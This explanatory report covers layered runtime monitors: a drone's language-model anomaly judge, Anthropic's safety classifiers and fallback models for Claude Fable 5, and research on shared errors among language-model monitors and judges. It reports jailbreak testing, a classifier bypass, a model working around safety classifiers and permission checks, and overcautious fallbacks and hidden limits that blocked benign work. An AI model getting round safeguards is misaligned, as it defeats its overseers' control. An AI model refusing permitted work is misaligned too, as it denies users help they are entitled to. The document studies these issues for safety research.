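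For the slow stage, language models were given unusual air taxi scenes, some harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path, and some dangerous, such as a fighter jet. "Step by step" means the model assessed each object in writing before giving its answer.

| Model | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms on harmless scenes | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
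| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Llama 2, the smallest model, did little better than guessing. GPT-4 was much better at catching danger when it reasoned step by step, but this took longer, which matters for a moving robot. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Giving the slower model time to answer

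On the drone's hardware, the object detector and MPNet together took about 0.05 seconds. A reply over the internet took 3.1 seconds on average from GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds from GPT-4, both reasoning step by step. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. If it kept flying normally, a safe landing place could be out of reach by the time the answer arrived.

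Sinha and colleagues therefore extended the taxiing aircraft's method of keeping a fallback plan ready, so that several fallbacks remain available during the delay. The computer plans a normal route, plus a recovery route to each of several safe places, such as a car park and an open field. The recovery routes must be identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest time the slower model may take, and can separate after that. The normal route must share its first step with the recovery routes.

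Suppose the drone plans 4 seconds ahead and allows 1.5 seconds for an answer. When the alarm is raised, it already has routes to the car park and the field that are the same for the next 1.5 seconds. While it waits, it can continue towards its destination only if it could still reach both places in time, so it usually slows down. If the answer is "car park", it takes that route. If the scene is harmless, it resumes the delivery, so a false alarm disrupts it much less than it did the taxiing aircraft.

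Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone reaches the chosen safe place within the planning horizon plus one step if a plan exists at the start and the answer arrives within *K*. The proof does not cover whether the language model chooses the right place, or what happens if the fast stage never raises an alarm. It guarantees only that at least one fallback remains available during normal flight, though in the experiments several usually did. The researchers leave open how the drone should choose a fallback if the answer comes too late.

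In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the place the language model chose. A version of its planner that did not allow for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and a planner that looked for a recovery route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. However, the simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, about half the average the researchers measured for GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step.

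They also flew a real drone that was meant to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, the test drone diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding zone and hovered. In a third test, a keyboard on the ground set off the fast alarm because it was not among the objects on record. The language model classified it as harmless, and the drone landed on the red box as planned. These flights showed that the parts work together, but there were too few to estimate an error rate.

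### Results on driving scenes

Sinha and colleagues also tested fast detectors on simulated driving scenes modelled on documented failures of self-driving cars, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard and a lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights. All the unusual scenes in this test required intervention.

| Monitor | What it receives | Dangerous scenes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
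| SCOD, a conventional detector of unfamiliar inputs | Signals from the car's object detector | 40% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, another conventional detector | Signals from the car's object detector | 40% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | List of objects | 74% | 19% |
| MPNet vectors | List of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral vectors | List of objects | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP vectors | Picture | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Picture | 89% | 10% |
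| CLIP vectors, no familiar routes on record | Picture | 99% | 57% |

Monitors built on broadly trained models caught far more dangerous scenes than the two conventional detectors. The comparison somewhat favours the MPNet and Mistral monitors, which received a correct list of objects from the simulator instead of the output of a real object detector. But CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, worked directly from the camera and still caught more than twice as many dangerous scenes as SCOD at about the same false alarm rate.

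The last row shows how often harmless novelty raises an alarm. The test routes appeared both with and without dangerous objects, so CLIP's record of ordinary pictures normally included the routes where the dangers later appeared. When the researchers removed those routes from the record, the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because the monitor now flagged streets that were merely new to it. A car that regularly drives in new places would have this problem constantly. According to Sinha and colleagues, such differences in appearance do not affect the monitors that use lists of objects.

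A slower judge could remove many of these false alarms, but it would also miss some errors. A rough estimate can use the car that makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are dangerous errors, and whose fallback does harm on 2% of alarms. The estimate assumes that the fast stage catches 95% of the errors with a 5% false alarm rate, as Mistral did, and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates as in the air taxi scenes. Without a monitor, the car does harm 1,000 times.

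| Monitor | Errors missed | Needless fallbacks | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 50 | 49,950 | 1,068 |
| With GPT-3.5, step by step | 221 | 13,986 | 516 |
| With GPT-4, step by step | 155 | 4,995 | 271 |

On these figures, the fast stage alone would do slightly more harm than having no monitor, even though it catches 95% of the errors. Adding GPT-4 as a judge triples the misses but prevents nine out of ten needless fallbacks, and here that benefit outweighs the extra misses. The estimate combines results from two different tests and assumes the two stages make independent mistakes. It also assumes the car can wait 19 seconds for GPT-4's answer, which would rarely be possible in traffic.

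Sinha and colleagues suggest that the fast stage could learn from the language model's classifications, so that a harmless object such as the keyboard would raise an alarm only once. This would save time, but if the language model once misclassified a real danger as harmless, the fast stage would add it to the record of ordinary scenes and might never raise the alarm for it again.

As with SafetyNet, neither stage can detect a danger that the object detector leaves off its list. In these experiments, the detector sometimes labelled ordinary stop signs in the simulator as images of stop signs, which made a normal street look like the billboard scene that the monitor was supposed to catch.

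## Claude Fable 5 and the classifiers that switch to another model

Sinha and colleagues' drone consulted a language model when its camera picked up something unfamiliar, whereas in Claude Fable 5 a language model is the primary network. Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and called it more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. Smaller networks called safety classifiers check what users ask and what Fable 5 writes, mainly for prohibited content about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags either one, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8.

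### A monitor that looks for misuse

The monitors for cars, aircraft and robots mostly check for malfunctions, but Fable 5's classifiers check for misuse. They don't flag wrong advice about a tax return, but they are meant to flag a question about how to break into a hospital's computers, because a correct answer would be dangerous. A miss is a harmful request that Fable 5 answers, and a false alarm is a harmless request that the system sends to another model.

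Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that biology requests are switched to a weaker model because it cannot help a malicious user as much. Some vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

Switching to the fallback model protects against a harmful request only if the fallback is less capable of the harmful task than Fable 5 or has its own safeguards that block the request. Otherwise, the user gets the same help from either model.

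The difference in ability between the two models also determines how much a false alarm worsens the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8 during that test, so the gap between the two models' own answers may be larger.

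Anthropic uses separate monitoring to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. In a September 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer uploads a program to the Claude app and asks Fable 5 to find a security flaw and write code that exploits it. The classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a classifier, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

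In this case, a classifier flags the request before Fable 5 has written anything. The app reruns the request on Opus 4.8, notifies the developer of the switch, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

Sometimes a request looks harmless and the classifiers flag only the answer. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, the partial answer then stays in place and Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped. The switch cannot take back what the user has already read, so when it happens late it can only prevent further harm.

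After an alarm, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user selects Fable 5 again. This prevents rapid switching back and forth, but one false alarm can leave much of a long conversation with the weaker model. Switching back may trigger the same alarm, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Editing the request often helps. If users turn off automatic switching, an alarm pauses the conversation instead.

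Programmers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to set up the fallback themselves. Bricken and colleagues warn that every call to the model must include it, or a flagged request will return a refusal. Such a request is also refused if Opus 4.8 is overloaded. When several agents work together, only the one that triggered the classifier moves to Opus 4.8, so different models may write different parts of the same project.

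### Training a classifier from written rules

Collecting real examples of people planning biological attacks would be slow and dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic instead generates training examples from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that sets out permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid explaining how to acquire restricted ones.

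The process has four steps:

1. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes questions about the topics in the constitution, with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another language model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
3. Software translates and rephrases the examples, and adds known types of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. A language model also invents new attacks.
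4. Engineers add a large collection of harmless material and train existing language models on all of it to act as classifiers.

The constitution makes the classifiers easier to update. When Anthropic wants to change what they block, it can rewrite the rules and generate new examples without waiting for new attacks. The classifiers can still miss kinds of misuse that neither the rules nor the generated examples cover.

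In the 2025 prototype, the primary and the classifiers monitoring it both came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they shared most of their original training and differed mainly in their later training. Some similarity is useful, because an attacker can exploit any language or code that the primary can process and the monitor cannot. But a monitor from the same family may also fail on the same inputs as the primary.

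One classifier checked the question and another checked the answer as the primary wrote it. After each token, a word or part of a word, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the answer stopped. During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually moved from judging each estimate separately to judging the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since one high estimate is enough to end the answer.

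### Strict tests and practical versions

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and estimate that 183 actively participated. To earn a reward of up to $15,000, testers had to find a universal jailbreak, a method that would work on all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, no one reported a method that produced answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

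The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, which used smaller classifiers and targeted chemical weapons content, refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%.

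The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider rules from the human test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, its false alarm rate was about 1.74%. It resisted a sample of the earlier attacks better than the prototype had, but the testers had designed those attacks for the prototype.

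One tester's apparent universal jailbreak was due to a fault in the switch. The classifier triggered correctly, but the system then sent up to 128 more tokens before stopping.

### Two classifiers that read different things

A weakness of the 2025 design was that one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This was harder to bypass but used 50% more compute.

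To reduce the compute needed, they split the work into two stages, much as Sinha and colleagues did for the drone. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. An alarm from the first classifier does not block the answer, so engineers can set that classifier's threshold low.

In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to signals inside the primary network. If *ψ* is the list of signals at the current token, the probe computes

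*z* = *w* · *ψ* + *b*

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A higher *z* means the exchange looks more harmful. The system uses a running average of *z*, so one unusual word does not set off an alarm. The probe adds almost no computation because the primary has already computed the signals.

If the average is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

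The table compares the four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Running cost (old design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
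| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly uses less compute, but the evidence that it protects better is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one serious bypass. At the old design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average. If attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

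Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new architecture.

They compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attacks to measure how independent the classifiers were. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers did.

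The probe reads the primary's internal signals, while the other classifiers read the text. As with Gottschalk and colleagues' rotated digits, giving the networks different views of the same case made their mistakes less alike. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which somewhat favours the combinations. However, combining the probe and the separate classifier with equal weights worked almost as well.

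OpenAI also checks content in two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier determines whether the content concerns biology, and one that uses more compute examines only the content that does. They don't describe any switch to a weaker model.

### The safety margin

In its launch post, Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers extend its earlier ones, with wider coverage. The new classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories.

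| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

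The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. It also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and an attacker's wording lowers the score of a harmful request from 0.7 to 0.4. The request gets through if the alarm threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.2. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

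Most users have no harmful intent, so alarm precision is probably low. False alarms are easier to tolerate here than in a car that brakes, because the fallback model still writes a useful answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch so that it could release the model's other abilities widely.

Better classifiers cannot remove all these false alarms, because a security consultant with a client's permission and a criminal without it may send exactly the same request. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who is doing the work and what they are authorised to do. Its verification programmes therefore give approved organisations access with fewer restrictions.

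### Complaints in the first week

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with Sonnet 4.5's 0.05% refusal rate, which counts individual requests and comes from a system with narrower rules. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, the weaker model, as did suspected distillation attempts, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing one.

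Users could see when these classifiers triggered a switch, but Anthropic had also placed hidden limits on using Fable 5 for AI research. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, these limits silently degraded the model's answers. Critics objected that the limits interfered with public-interest research and made it hard to trust Anthropic's models.

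A hidden fallback makes false alarms harder to correct, because a researcher who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the model failed or a safeguard intervened, and so cannot report the mistake. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic abandoned the hidden limits on 10 June, the day after the launch. Requests for help with training the most advanced language models would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

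The company kept the restriction itself. It told Fortune (2026) that the restriction was meant partly to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips and software, and that it did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work.

### Suspension and return

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the order barred foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

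The bypass had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several competitors could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration code. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor because it reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the controls.

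The 99% figure measures performance against one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would detect a new one. The fallback also adds little protection in this case, because the system now sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. Blocking the technique would matter more if attackers could use it for tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

The danger of a miss therefore depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can discover it. A jailbreak that provides nothing beyond existing tools receives the lowest rating.

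### Narrower biology rules and newer fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. After the update, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology triggered the classifier far less often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

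If the new classifier still catches everything Anthropic wants to block, about 85% of the original classifier's biology fallbacks came from requests the company now considers safe enough to allow. Even the remaining 15% includes legitimate professional research. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally respond to harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate, so some of the roughly 85% reduction could come from additional misses.

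In September, the company also announced fewer cybersecurity interventions. Some users could expect roughly 60% fewer per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Axios also mentions an 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, which matches the August figure and may refer to the same update.

By October 2026, Anthropic had extended the arrangement to other models. The table combines Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

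| Model the user selected | Fallback for cybersecurity | Fallback for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | None |

Opus 5 is a fallback for biology, but for cybersecurity it is a primary model that needs its own fallback. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research tasks that could create significant risk. Opus 5's biology safeguards are similar to those of Opus 4.8.

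At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By October, it was charging for such requests in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, to make repeated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says these categories have the lowest false alarm rates, but users still pay when a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless request in one of them.

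### What outside testers and users found

Anthropic reported both the figures for fallbacks in ordinary use and a test in which Fable 5, with the classifiers on, made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. In that test, flagged requests were blocked instead of being sent to Opus 4.8, and nobody tried to evade the safeguards.

Some outside tests are public only through Anthropic's summaries. In its launch post, Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. An unnamed partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests the partner sent, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed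 that they were extraordinarily strong.

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several organisations that measure models' abilities could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The rate for people who do particular kinds of work can therefore be much higher than the average of under 5% of sessions.

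Users' reports give a similar impression but are not enough to establish a rate. A journalist at Understanding AI gave the question "What is protein?" as an example of how strict Fable 5's filters were in its first week. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. As of October, Anthropic still told users on its help page to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

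None of these sources gives the share of real misuse that the classifiers catch. Anthropic can count the alarms, but a harmful request that a classifier misses looks like any other request. An attacker can also spread a project over many requests that each seem harmless. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly so that it can search for attacks that no single alarm revealed.

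## Language models that share each other's errors

Anthropic built its prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they monitored. A designer could use another company's model as the monitor, but the two companies have probably trained their models on much of the same text. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several models side by side and acting only on answers that enough of them support. It recommends different vendors, architectures and training data so that the models do not all make the same mistakes, but it reports no measurements. Researchers who have measured the overlap in different models' errors have found it to be large.

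### Agreement on answers and agreement on errors

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Suppose two pairs of models each answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Both right | 82 | 50 |
| Only one right | 16 | 20 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 6 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0 | 24 |
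| Raw agreement | 82% | 74% |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 0% | 80% |

Pair A agrees more often, but pair B shares far more mistakes. If one model in each pair monitors the other and raises an alarm when they disagree, the monitor catches all 10 of the primary's errors in pair A and 16 of 40 in pair B.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a similarity score:

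*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models put average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂ on the right answer and every question has *m* options, it is

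*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

The first term covers agreement on right answers. The second assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining options. For pair A, expected agreement is 81.3% and *κ* is 0.04, close to independence. For pair B, expected agreement is 41.3% and *κ* is 0.56. Unlike the error correlation, *κ* treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which suits a monitor that compares answers. However, it still counts agreement on right answers, as Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, so it does not isolate shared failures.

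### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models got wrong. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
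|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the HELM questions, a monitor that compares answers would therefore miss about 60% of the cases where both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from human ratings was about 0.65.

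Some shared features predict which models make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 13 points more of their joint errors. The predictors that Kim and colleagues describe do not include the training text, so the study cannot show how much of the overlap comes from shared data.

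The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Some of these errors may be faults in the tests. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a collection of more than 12,000 difficult questions. On seven of the 160, at least 36 models gave the same wrong answer, so the official answers to those seven could be mistaken.

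### Judges that approve familiar mistakes

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. A judge that marks a wrong answer as right has missed an error, just like a monitor that fails to raise an alarm when the network it monitors is wrong.

Goel and colleagues gave 8,707 questions to 39 models, both with and without answer options. They calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the official solution. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because models that answer more questions correctly also tend to be more similar to capable judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

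In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used a judge's answers as the answer key. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever the judge had answered incorrectly. A monitor with this weakness would miss errors it shared with the primary and raise false alarms when the primary was right and the monitor was wrong.

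Goel and colleagues caution that these results show an association but do not establish its cause. Testing whether similarity is the cause would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

### Better models, more similar errors

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, because harder questions produced only slightly more similarity.

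Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models, which come from three companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent models would. On 300 safety cases from a second dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the models' majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average model.

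Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shared few errors with the leading models. The errors of a small model and a leading model had an average correlation of only 0.07. However, a small model's own errors cause false alarms, which counts against its apparent advantage as a monitor. The following estimate uses the group averages from Hossain and colleagues. It assumes that the primary is a leading model and that the monitor raises an alarm whenever it prefers the other response.

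| Per 1,000 choices | Another leading model as monitor | Small open-weight model as monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's accuracy | 89% | 66% |
| Primary's errors | 110 | 110 |
| Caught | 55 | 62 |
| Missed | 55 | 48 |
| False alarms | 55 | 292 |
| Alarm precision | 50% | 18% |

The small model catches seven more errors and raises 237 more false alarms. If every error is dangerous, it is the better monitor only when the fallback causes harm on fewer than about 3% of alarms. Low error correlation helps only a little when the monitor is wrong a third of the time.

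Adding more judges does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as *k* correlated ones is

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

With *k* = 9 and an average error correlation of *ρ* = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of cases and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

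Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Kohli also used how much the people disagreed as a measure of difficulty. The panel scored 22 points below what independent judges with the same error rates would achieve, and difficulty measured this way accounted for only about 7% of that gap. But what is hard for language models may differ from what is hard for people, so part of the remaining gap could still come from difficulty that human disagreement doesn't measure.

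### Programs written by different models

Computer programs are a cleaner test, because running them shows whether they fail. In two 2026 studies, language models wrote many programs for the same task, and researchers counted how often the programs failed together.

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with programs written by 23 models in five coding systems, using three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases. The other 21 failed at least once. Among 158 pairs of these failing programs from different coding systems, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many of the programs calculated the circle passing through all three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

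Voting reduced the average number of failures, and 68% of trios had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 12 models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers counted a program as reliable if it passed every remaining test for its problem. Single programs were reliable 88% of the time, compared with 90% for groups of three with a majority vote and 91% for groups of five.

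Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement they would have achieved if they had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, they achieved 24%. Changing the programming language helped less than changing the model, and changing the prompt hardly helped. Even so, the best pair of models reached 97%, less than the 98% that GPT-OSS, the strongest model, reached alone.

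In this study, stronger models failed less like other models, which seems to contradict Goel and colleagues. A likely explanation is that only a few of the 12 models were strong, so strong models were mostly compared with weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues also found few shared errors in such mixed pairs. Among the models writing programs, the least similar pair was GPT-OSS, with 80% of its programs fully correct, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 45%.

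### The case for a specialised monitor

Like SafetyNet, a language-model monitor can have a narrower task than the primary model. Supporters of specialised monitors argue that this narrower task, or extra training, lets the monitor catch errors even if both models were first trained on the same text. Goel and colleagues note that checking a solution is sometimes easier than producing one, but expect that similarity between the models may still matter in such cases.

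Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three small models as judges, but this specialised training alone only slightly reduced the average correlation between their errors, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is a weak test of the argument, because all three models received the same kind of training, which did not reward them for differing.

Goel and colleagues trained small models on 15 language tasks and compared them with models several times larger. The small specialists were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the large models before any training on the tasks. A specialist could therefore be a useful monitor for a larger general model. But training the large models on the correct answers raised their accuracy to 86.3%, so a designer with suitable training data might do better to use it to train the primary network rather than a monitor.

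Once both had specialised, the small model added less. At least one of the two was right on 89.2% of questions, so the small model was right on about a fifth of those that the large one got wrong. On another 10% of all questions, the small model was wrong and the large one was right. When only one model was right, their disagreement would therefore have pointed to an error by the large model only about 22% of the time.

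A direct test would train the same monitor on different datasets and count how many of a primary's errors each version missed. No such experiment from 2026 was found outside the literature on control protocols, which are procedures for using models that may be deliberately working against their users. The closest is *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which trains three versions of a safety classifier on three collections of labelled prompts. All three add small trainable components to the same unchanged Llama model. The experiment tests whether the classifiers recognise unsafe prompts, but not whether they fail on the same inputs as a primary.

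Designers can at least compare candidate monitors before choosing one. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. Larger savings mean the texts share more patterns. After they corrected for how often each character occurs, the most different pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers across ten other tests as the most similar pairs. The link between shared patterns and shared errors was modest, but similarity in the answers' meaning predicted almost none of the excess agreement. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.
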